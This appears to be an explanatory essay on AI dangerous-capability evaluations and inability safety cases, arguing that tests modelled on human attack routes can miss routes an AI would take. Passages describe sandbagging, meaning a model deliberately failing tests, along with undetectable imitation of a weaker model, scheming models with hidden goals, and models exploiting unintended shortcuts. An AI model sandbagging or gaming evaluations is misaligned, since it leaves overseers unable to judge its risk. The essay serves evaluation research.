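# Do AI capability evaluations miss routes that human experts would not take?

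## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and what can a failed test prove?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would help bring about serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's network or coaching a beginner towards a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests before they release a new model, and several governments have set up institutes that run them too. In September 2023, companies began to publish policies on how they would test for severe risks and respond to them. Sixteen companies promised such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the research group METR, which runs such tests itself, lists twelve companies that have published one.

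Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a system can do when it tries, while alignment research studies what it tends to do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, notes that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, for instance by obediently helping a malicious user. It also distinguishes impressive skills from dangerous ones, which materially weaken a constraint on a credible way of causing harm. A model that writes propaganda in bulk, for example, does not remove the need to find an audience.

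### The vocabulary, on a harmless case

Suppose parents keep biscuits in a tin with a stiff lid, on a high shelf, and wonder whether their five-year-old can get at them. Their *threat model* describes who might cause the harm, by what steps, and what stands in the way. In this case, the child might use a chair, and the obstacles are the height of the shelf and the stiff lid. A *route* is a sequence of steps from a starting point to the goal, such as fetching the chair, climbing up and prising off the lid. The *bottleneck* is the step on that route that is hardest or takes the most resources for those who follow it, which here is prising off the lid.

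The parents don't want to use the real tin for the test, so they give the child an empty jar with an equally stiff lid. The jar is a *proxy task*, a safer or simpler task whose result stands in for the real one. *Elicitation* is whatever they do to bring out the child's best performance, such as promising a reward or allowing ten tries. If they know that most seven-year-olds open the jar within a minute, they have a *human baseline*, the score or time of people given the same task, which helps them interpret the result. The test is a *capability evaluation* because it measures what the child can do when trying, not whether the child is inclined to steal. If the child fails and the parents conclude that the biscuits are safe, they have made an *inability argument*, which in AI is the case that a model is safe because tests show it cannot do the harmful thing.

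Then the child knocks the tin off the shelf with a broom, and the lid comes off when the tin hits the floor. The jar was a sound test of whether the child could open a lid, but the parents had mistaken opening a lid for a *necessary step*, one that every route to the goal must include.

### The usual procedure

Two accounts broadly agree on how evaluators work in practice. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) is by critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and *Frontier Capability Assessments* is by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the models.

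Evaluators start by naming a harm. In practice they choose from a short list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI systems that do AI research on their own. Specialists in the field then write threat scenarios describing how someone would cause the harm. They usually base these on historical data and their own analysis of what future models might do, so the record of how people have done such things shapes the test from an early stage.

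Evaluators use the scenarios to choose proxy tasks, which often test a bottleneck. If specialists believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices, the evaluators measure whether a model can help novices complete laboratory procedures. A more expensive alternative is to simulate a long stretch of the scenario from end to end, with and without the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, this removes the need to assume that any particular skill is the bottleneck.

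Next, evaluators try to draw out the model's abilities, a step called elicitation. They try different prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and run it in software that lets it act over many steps (a "scaffold"). They may train it further on the task, and they often use a version that refuses fewer requests, since a refusal can hide an ability. How far they go depends on the threat model, so a test for misuse by amateurs needs less effort than one for misuse by a state.

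Last, they extrapolate from the results to a verdict on risk, often by comparing them with a human baseline. If a novice using the model performs well below expert level on the key technical tasks, developers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains and the risk is low. But the Forum warns that evaluators may have specified the wrong bottleneck, so a model that fails the test may still contribute to the harm in ways nobody measured.

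Barnett and Thiergart state the usually implicit inference that if evaluators cannot get a model to do well on the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous capability and so is safe to deploy. This holds only if the threat modelling covers every relevant way of causing harm, the elicitation is good enough, and success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. The inference fails if there is an "unanticipated alternative path" to the harm. Barnett and Thiergart think these assumptions might be justified for human misuse, where evaluators need only understand the threat as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify them for AI systems acting on their own, because such systems may exploit weaknesses "in inhuman ways" that require no competence at the proxy.

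### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A model that finds and exploits a flaw in a piece of software has shown that it can do so, whatever happens in later tests. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound, meaning that the system can do at least this much. The model may still do better or worse on a real target than on the test. A failure shows only that this attempt at this task, with these tools, did not work. It does not establish an upper bound, which would be a limit on what the system can do.

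Their best example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the vulnerabilities of one common type. A separate effort, Project Naptime, then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, points out that the model was not in fact dangerous, but that Meta, which ran the original tests, was wrong to think they had ruled the danger out. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when it counted several attempts instead of one. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, a claim about capability that omits the elicitation "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". *Restricting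 the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore recommends that developers publish each result as a lower bound and disclose the conditions behind it.

It would be a mistake to conclude that failures carry no information. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much they carry. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial draws a harmful output from a model that really is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it draws one from a model whose risk is acceptable. After n independent trials without a harmful output, the odds that the model is dangerous change by the factor

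((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ.

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one clean trial divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Suppose instead that a benchmark has 520 prompts, and that a dangerous model produces harm on one prompt in a hundred and an acceptable model half as often. If no prompt produces harm, the odds fall by a factor of about fourteen, which is stronger evidence than one observed harm would be. But if the dangerous model produces harm on one prompt in a thousand, and the acceptable model still half as often, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence.

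The formula also shows how an unforeseen route can make a failed test uninformative. A failed test is informative only to the extent that a capable system would have passed it. Evaluators who set q₁ high assume that a capable system would go through the step they chose. If it would reach the goal another way, it may do no better on that step than a harmless system. In that case q₁ falls to q₀, and the factor is 1 however many times they repeat the test.

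A model may also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mahran (2026) proves in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that a system that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can answer as though it did not, but a system that draws coarser ones cannot fake the missing distinctions under exhaustive testing. Pressing the system harder does not remove this asymmetry. Only an evaluator that draws finer distinctions helps, and Mahran shows that no evaluator can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model from behaviour alone.

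Developers have nonetheless based release decisions on failed tests. When releasing its Claude 4 models in May 2025, Anthropic described one set of hacking exercises as "effective rule-out evaluations", reasoning that a model without those skills was unlikely to give experts meaningful help. It also released the smaller model, Sonnet 4, without the stronger biological safeguards it applied to the larger one, because Sonnet 4's test results were below Anthropic's thresholds. Stein-Perlman objects that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly did not explain why their results implied safety, or what results would have changed their minds, even where models matched human experts.

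In biology, the reasoning soon changed for the strongest models. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reports that between May and August 2025, those three companies and xAI all began to say that their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities, and to justify releasing them by pointing to safeguards.

### The inability argument and its 2024 cyber template

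Engineers present arguments of this kind in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case for an AI model can argue that the model is unable to do harm, that controls would stop it from doing harm, or that it could do harm but can be trusted not to.

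*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, was the first detailed template for the inability version. It was meant to make explicit an argument that developers were already making implicitly. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim into parts specific enough to test.

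| Stage | What the developer claims | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the risk | Neither conventional nor novel cyberattacks pose unacceptable risk | The two kinds together cover every attack |
| List risk models | No listed combination of attacker, method and target is a concern | The list omits nothing that matters |
| Choose proxy tasks | The model cannot raise an attacker to a higher skill tier on test exercises | Failure on the exercises implies failure in reality |
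| Run the tests | Scores stay below the threshold in every set-up | Evaluators brought out the model's best, and it did not sandbag |

The worked example concerns a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with no security training, who wants to find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators want to know whether the model lifts this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find a string of text hidden in a target system. Ideally, evaluators first measure how people at each tier perform unaided and use these baselines to set the thresholds. If the model scores below these thresholds, evaluators can work back up the table to the claim that the model is safe to deploy.

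The list of risk models is the most important link here. Goemans and colleagues leave developers to compile a comprehensive list of unacceptable risk models and to justify the selection with outside risk research or review. As a shortcut, they say developers should test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities, since an AI model too weak for these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That inference is reasonable if the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for machines. But the template's tiers describe human actors, from a novice with $1,000 to a state that may spend $1 billion on an operation, and an AI model that could do some tasks people find hard but not some they find easy would undermine the inference.

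Goemans and colleagues put attacks by methods that nobody yet knows into the "novel" category, which makes the division complete by definition. But they accept that developers may be unable to foresee such attacks well enough to test for them. They rely instead on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. They concede that harm could occur before monitoring leads to a response, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. In 2024 they regarded AI-enabled novel attacks as speculative. Yet in a footnote on elicitation they raise the same worry on a smaller scale, that a model might fail to learn from the demonstrations in its extra training and still find "another strategy that is successful and that the evaluators did not think of". In their conclusion, they list "Have we identified all relevant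 risk models?" among the questions that often remain open.

One uncertain step can greatly reduce confidence in the whole argument. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) took a fragment of this template with seven independent parts, all of which had to hold, and found that 95 per cent confidence in the whole required 99.3 per cent confidence in each part. By the same logic, if a developer is only 80 per cent sure that the list of risk models is complete, the argument supports at most 80 per cent confidence in its conclusion, whatever the test results.

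Barrett later led a six-person review of an inability argument that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind had reasoned that a model pursuing hidden goals could cause severe harm only if it had, among other things, the stealth of the most skilled humans. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that DeepMind had not shown that this much stealth was necessary. In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, a single faulty update disrupted 8.5 million Windows systems without anyone needing to hide anything. An accident is an imperfect guide to deliberate sabotage, but this one shows that severe harm can come through an ordinary channel. A follow-up by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), lists as still open the more general objection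 that a comparison with human skill may understate the risk, because an AI may use "non-human strategies with no human analogue".

How often do AI systems reach a goal by a route that skilled people would not take? When they do, would tests that follow the human route miss the capability? If such misses are common, a model's failure on a test is weaker evidence of safety than people have assumed in many release decisions, and evaluators need a way to look for routes that nobody has listed.

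## Where do human methods enter the evaluations now in use?

Evaluators draw on human practice when they write threat scenarios, divide them into steps, choose a bottleneck and rank tasks by difficulty. They sometimes draw on it during elicitation too, by showing a model worked solutions. Any of these choices can leave out a route that people do not take. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) documents most of them for Google DeepMind's cyber evaluations.

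### Google DeepMind's cyber framework

Sophisticated cyberattacks have taken so much time, skill and money that only well-resourced groups could mount them. Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger of AI is that it could greatly reduce what the most demanding parts of an attack require. Their framework would track the cost of attacks much as statisticians track inflation, by repricing a representative "basket" of attacks as AI improves.

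They filled the basket from records of real attacks. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries. To these the researchers added breach investigations by the security firm Mandiant and a public database of major incidents. They settled on seven patterns:

- phishing, which tricks people into giving access
- malware
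- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
- interception of messages between two parties
- SQL injection, which attacks the database behind a website
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages that other people visit
- zero-day attacks, which use flaws that nobody has yet disclosed or fixed

They prioritized patterns that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. To judge the likely benefit, they looked for stages where the need for human ingenuity, time or specialist skill had held attackers back.

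The published examples from the catalogue are mostly familiar work, such as researching known software flaws, making fraudulent emails more persuasive and getting help with scripts. A catalogue like this is good evidence of how people misuse AI now, but it cannot contain a method that nobody has tried.

Rodriguez and colleagues divided attacks into steps using the Cyberattack Chain, the defence company Lockheed Martin's seven-phase model of how an intrusion typically unfolds. They then asked ten offensive-security experts at Google to estimate the cost of thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each phase, the experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a median Google security expert would need to repeat it without AI tools. The researchers converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000, and called a phase a bottleneck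 if it accounted for at least 10 per cent of an attack's total cost.

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponisation (preparing the tools) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery (getting them to the target) | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation (using a flaw to get in) | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation (gaining a lasting foothold) | 2 | 3.2% |
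| Command and control (directing the compromised machines) | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives (theft, sabotage or another goal) | 5 | 17.6% |

The last figure depends heavily on SolarWinds and falls to 11 per cent without it. The experts also estimated the least that a sophisticated attacker might need for each phase, so that the historical attackers' mistakes would not inflate the estimates. This corrects for steps the attackers did badly, but not for the possibility that a different set of steps would have required less.

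The shares determine how much a given AI skill seems to matter. If a model halves the cost of weaponisation and changes nothing else, an attack becomes about 18 per cent cheaper on these averages. If the model instead does all of installation for free, the saving is about 3 per cent. Both figures assume that the attacker keeps to the old route. An attacker who could get one phase almost free might redesign the attack to rely on it, and the saving could be much larger than that phase's historical share. Inflation statisticians have a similar problem when shoppers switch to goods outside the basket. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt and plan to update their basket as new misuse comes to light, but a new route can enter the test only after somebody has used it.

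The tests used 50 capture-the-flag exercises from a private library built by the company Pattern Labs, so that no model would have seen the answers in training. Experts sorted the exercises into four levels by the skill an attacker would need. "Easy" exercises were within reach of practitioners with limited experience, while "hard" ones would challenge even experienced practitioners.

In early 2025, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 exercises, according to the latest version of the paper (the first version gave 12). It solved both trivial exercises, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that AI at that time mainly added speed and scale.

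The model succeeded most often at staying hidden (40 per cent), followed by malware development (30 per cent), gathering information (11 per cent) and exploiting vulnerabilities (6 per cent). The researchers note that staying hidden matters mainly during installation and command and control, which together make up less than a tenth of the average human cost. They suggest that the model did well at staying hidden because those exercises needed fewer long sequences of perfect syntax. Many of its failures elsewhere were syntax errors, such as invented command options, which would not delay a human professional for long.

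The model's bottleneck differed from the one in the cost table. This is limited evidence, from 50 exercises and one old model, but it is what one would expect if the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for machines. The framework could detect this bottleneck because its exercises covered evasion as well as the more expensive phases. Rodriguez and colleagues say that other evaluations often overlooked evasion.

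### How Google uses the approach now

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) builds on the same method. Google again asked experts to estimate the cost of each phase of major attacks, and estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. It derived four key skills from the attacks: reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and staying hidden. Google believes that automating these skills is "the path through which AI can be used to reduce the resources needed" for sophisticated attacks. If that is right, a model that lacks the skills cannot greatly reduce those resources. However, historical attacks can support the claim only for the routes that historical attackers took.

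Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard exercises, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google warns that this is not a strict comparison, since the new model had more steps and better tools, and a single success in 75 attempts counted as a solution. On two of the 11, the model found a shortcut the designers had not intended. The score put the model above the "alert threshold", which Google sets somewhat below the dangerous level to give advance warning.

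Google had expected the old exercises to become too easy, and had commissioned 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro passed almost every hard test of the separate skills, but solved none of the 13 new exercises from end to end. Google concluded from this failure that the model was below the dangerous level.

In a simulation of a whole attack, a model that is poor at one step may find a way around it. But Google designed these simulations to require several stages, such as reconnaissance followed by exploitation, and used the seven attack patterns from the 2025 framework to choose what they cover. Human attackers' habits therefore still largely determine which attacks the model faces, although it has more freedom within each one.

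Human working habits also affect elicitation. Google's software had the model summarize what it had just observed and check its strategy before each action, and gave it a command line, Python and web search. This is roughly how a careful analyst works, and it probably helps the model. Some evaluators also train the model on demonstrations. If people wrote those demonstrations, a poor result may mean only that the human method does not suit the model.

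In biology and the other weapons domains, experts write scenarios, divide them into stages and judge whether the model gives more help at each stage than the internet does. Google also uses multiple-choice questions, and treats low scores as an indirect sign that a model is less likely to help an attacker. It reasons that the kind of information in the questions is "necessary, but not sufficient" for causing harm, which again implies that every route to harm includes a particular step.

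Google has one threshold for AI research that a model reaches if people have used it, by any method, to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. But Google based its judgment that Gemini 3 Pro fell short of this threshold on the model's scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take human engineers several hours. A model could speed up research in some way that RE-Bench does not measure, although Google argues that this is unlikely while scores on the benchmark remain low.

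Google's current policy is version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). Google sets its danger thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, by analysing "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and working out the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. If a model reaches no threshold, Google considers its risk acceptable, because the model should not have the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to the harm. This is an inability argument, and its reliability depends on how well the list of paths covers the ways a model could contribute to severe harm.

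Version 3.1 adds a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe. One level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers a model's ability to evade basic oversight and understand its own situation. Cyber has no lower tier, and its main threshold has the same wording as in the Gemini 3 Pro report. The new levels should give earlier warning along paths that Google has already identified, but they do not make Google more likely to notice a path it has missed. To find missed paths, Google relies on continuing research into new kinds of risk, outside experts and monitoring after release. The Gemini 3 Pro report also says that Google allows a safety margin for the limits of its threat modelling, but does not give the size of the margin.

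The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how the company tests its models and what safeguards they need, dealt with the gap more directly. It required Anthropic to argue that no important threat model goes untested, which evaluators usually assume without saying so.

That requirement is sensible but hard to meet. Specialists can show that they have covered every route they know about, and outsiders can check their list against past incidents, but we learn little from either about routes that nobody has listed.

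The case is easier to make when a physical constraint applies to everyone. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample policy for an imaginary AI developer, leaves nuclear weapons out of one of its risk tiers because nuclear material is extremely hard to acquire and a frontier AI model could not overcome that obstacle. Cyberattacks face few such obstacles.

### Difficulty in human working hours

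The same sample policy also measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they would take human experts. Its first cyber tier covers a model that could carry out damaging attacks on its own for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. The test is whether the model succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A second tier, added in November 2025, raises the figure to 40 hours and calls for security strong enough to stop sophisticated state-level attackers from stealing the model. METR wrote the document to show how a company might meet legal requirements in Europe and California, and says it does not represent METR's own recommendations.

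The measure behind these tiers is the *time horizon*, which METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them mostly the same instructions and tools as the AI. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The AI then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. In a common form of that curve, the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

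p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. If β is 1, the chance is 80 per cent on tasks a quarter as long as *h*, and 20 per cent on tasks four times as long.

People affect METR's time horizon through the choice of tasks and the ranking of their difficulty. Agents do not have to use human methods, because METR scores most tasks by checking the result automatically, with a separate check for cheating. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would, so the horizon does not measure how long an AI system can work by itself.

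METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

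The intervals are so wide partly because long tasks are scarce. The suite that METR (2026) released in January had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took people eight hours or more. According to Cotra, human times for the longest tasks are also more often guesses than measurements.

In November 2026 METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models were still improving exponentially on some kinds of work but were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

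On average, tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems, and the curve depends on this. The match is much looser for individual tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its success on these tasks therefore depended on something that human time does not measure.

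Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, statistically tested how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes humans, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but it rises fairly steadily outside that range. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

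The human times also contain errors. In November 2026 the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to account for failed human attempts, which METR's averages leave out. This raised the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

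That is reassuring for anyone who wants to know how fast AI is improving, but less reassuring for a developer with a fixed threshold. If an error of the same size affected the tasks behind an eight-hour cyber tier, the true value for a model measured at eight hours might be 3.5 hours or 18 hours.

For tasks that no one who tried could complete, METR has to estimate how long success would have taken. The scale therefore lacks human measurements for these tasks, which are among those where an AI system's approach might differ most from human methods.

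Time horizons also depend on the kind of work measured. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those from the OpenAI data and 41 times as long as those from the Google data. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. METR would expect such a gap, since its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most real work is messier and depends on background knowledge. An "eight-hour" result therefore means little without a description of the tasks involved.

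For dangerous capabilities, I worry more about the averaging. A model with a horizon well below eight hours can still succeed reliably on a few tasks that take people much longer, as the scatter in GPT-5's results suggests. If one of those tasks were enough for a serious attack, the average would not show it. Evaluators could catch it only by including that task in the test and looking at its result separately.

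### Why evaluators start from what people do

Evaluators have good reasons for working from real attacks. These leave evidence, so when Rodriguez and colleagues say that weaponisation was expensive, other specialists can check the estimate against cases such as Stuxnet or WannaCry. An imagined attack that only an AI system would attempt has no such record, so nobody can check its estimated cost. A threat model made up of such attacks could also grow without limit.

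Defenders can also act on the results. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that an organisation cannot work out what to do next from a high score on an ordinary hacking exercise. A high score for avoiding detection after a break-in is more useful, because security teams already divide their work by stage of attack and can strengthen the part that AI has made easier to attack. They can also have a "red team" of friendly attackers rehearse the threat with AI's help, using techniques that real groups are known to favour.

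Human measures also make results comparable. Success rates of 40 per cent on one set of exercises and 60 per cent on another cannot be compared without knowing how hard the exercises were. Hours and dollars provide a rough common unit across tasks, models and years, and policymakers can understand them without knowing the benchmarks. The problems with METR's scale are a reason to read it with its error bars, but they don't favour raw scores, which have the same problems and make them harder to see.

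Perhaps the best reason to base evaluations on human methods is that most of the misuse that evaluators worry about would involve human attackers. People tend to use a new tool for work they already know how to do, and Google's catalogue of 12,000 attempts fits that pattern. The cost of each phase without AI is the right starting point for evaluating how much AI would help a criminal with a familiar kind of attack.

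This reason weakens as the AI system does more of the planning. It also depends on a human record to learn from, which some threats lack. Google says its threat models for AI research are abstract, uncertain and without historical data, and it does not try to quantify how much a model would add to those risks.

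## When does failing the human route show that a system cannot reach the goal?

Evaluators sometimes train a model on a task before testing it, so that a poor score is less likely to come from bad prompting. They can train it on examples of the task done well, usually by people, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Hubinger (2023), in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, argued that training on examples is more reliable, because a model that learns from its own attempts could hide an ability by never trying the actions that would reveal it.

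A reader of the post raised an exception. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can score three million points in eight hours at Q*bert, an arcade game from 1982. Training the model on expert play might not be enough, since experts rely on many skills that are hard to learn. But a program trained by trial and error had already used a bug to get a huge score without those skills, and a model learning from its own attempts might find the same bug. Hubinger agreed and said that finding some way to do a task and doing it as people do are separate capabilities. Which one matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation.

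Hubinger thought it would often be more useful to test the human way. Someone who wants to know whether AI can take over skilled work learns little from a trick that works in one game. Skills also carry over to other tasks, so a program that is good at dodging enemies in Q*bert may be good at it in other games, where the bug is useless. Dangerous-capability evaluations are different, because an attack does the same damage whether or not an expert would recognise the method.

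### The Q*bert result

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) came across the bug while testing a simple training method from the 1970s on eight Atari games. In each round, their software made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network and had each one play a game. It then averaged the 50 best, giving more weight to higher scorers, to produce the network for the next round. The software ranked the copies only by score, and nobody showed the networks how people play.

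One of the resulting networks completed the first level of Q*bert and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game stayed on the first level, the platforms began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why. In another solution, the player jumped off the edge when an enemy was right beside it, and the enemy followed. This lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points to win the life back, so the network kept doing it.

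The bug did not work every time. The same network got a low score in 22 of 30 evaluation games, which differed only in their starting conditions. It averaged 263,242 points, nearly all of which must have come from the other eight games. Two more training runs with the same settings produced networks that averaged 16,673 and 5,137. A rival method from OpenAI, which the researchers rebuilt and trained for just as long, did no better than 12,775. An evaluator who used only the rival method would have missed the million-point score even if they had never looked at human play. Trial and error can also get stuck. In Seaquest, a submarine game, most runs produced a player that sat on the sea bed firing left and right until its oxygen ran out.

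Succeeding in eight games out of 30 would be a poor record for a product, but the same success rate could be enough for a dangerous capability, especially if an attacker can try again.

### Two routes to one score

An invented game makes the logic easier to follow. The goal is a score of one million, and expert players get there by Route A, which has five steps. Evaluators measure how often a program passes each step once it has passed the ones before, and get 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. The chance of completing the whole route is the product:

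0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.066

The program should succeed about 6.6 per cent of the time, and the third step is clearly what limits it. The evaluators report that it is unlikely to reach a million.

The program can also take Route B, which no expert uses. Route B has two steps, which the program passes at rates of 0.7 and 0.8, so the program succeeds 56 per cent of the time. The evaluators' measurements were all correct, but their estimate of how often the program can reach the goal is more than eight times too low. Testing Route A another thousand times would make the figure for Route A more precise but would not correct that estimate.

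If the rules of the game make the hard third step unavoidable, Route B must include it too, and its chance of success falls to 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 5.6 per cent. The evaluators are then right that the system is unlikely to succeed, even though they still don't know about Route B.

| Is the hard step on both routes? | Success by Route A | Success by Route B | Is the low verdict right? |
|---|---|---|---|
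| No | 6.6% | 56% | No |
| Yes | 6.6% | 5.6% | Yes |

The same reasoning covers any number of routes. Every success includes each necessary step, so on a single pass

P(reaching the goal) ≤ P(passing a necessary step).

In the second version of the game, that limit is 10 per cent, whatever other routes exist. In the first version, the hard step limits only Route A. Failing a bottleneck therefore rules out a capability only if the bottleneck is a necessary step. Many necessary steps are too easy to be useful to evaluators. For example, playing an arcade game requires switching on the machine, but testing for that would not separate good players from bad ones.

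Evaluators will rarely be certain that a step is necessary. Suppose they are 90 per cent sure about the third step in the game. If they are right, the program's best route succeeds 6.6 per cent of the time, and if they are wrong, 56 per cent. Their overall estimate should be

0.9 × 0.066 + 0.1 × 0.56 ≈ 0.115,

or 11.5 per cent. Almost half of this comes from the one-in-ten chance that they are wrong about the step, and no amount of further testing on that step would reduce it.

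Past cases cannot settle whether a step is necessary, so the argument has to rest on a constraint that binds everyone, such as the scarcity of nuclear material. Describing the step broadly also helps. The child who wanted the biscuits did not have to prise off the lid, but did have to open the tin somehow. However, a broadly described step is hard to test, because any test uses a particular version of it. The parents could test the child's grip on a jar, but they had no general test of whether a child could open a tin.

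### A formal version from educational testing

Psychologists who design exams have long had to decide whether a question needs every one of several skills or just one of them. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, bring their models into AI evaluation. Let S₁ be 1 if the test-taker has the first relevant skill and 0 if not, and so on up to S_K. Under an "AND gate", the test-taker needs all the skills:

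η = S₁ × S₂ × … × S_K.

Under an "OR gate", any one is enough, as when a question has several methods of solution:

η = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) … (1 − S_K).

In both cases, η is 1 if the test-taker has what the question requires. Such a person still answers incorrectly with a small probability *s* (for "slip"). Someone without the required skills answers correctly with probability *g* (for "guess"), which also includes correct answers reached through shortcuts.

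Most practical goals combine the two gates, because a system needs only one route but must complete every step on it. Evaluators who infer a missing capability from a failed step treat the goal as a single AND gate and assume that *g* is close to zero. In the first version of the invented game, *g* is 0.56 for a program that lacks the hard skill, because Route B is available.

Exam designers can estimate *g* from the many people who have taken an exam, but that estimate may not hold for an AI system. Jo and Wilson point out that all these models grew out of work on human test-takers, whose mistakes are more or less random, while AI systems' mistakes vary systematically with the wording of a question, the settings and the context. An AI system could find the same shortcut every time, even if hardly any person finds it.

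### What happens when evaluators multiply the steps

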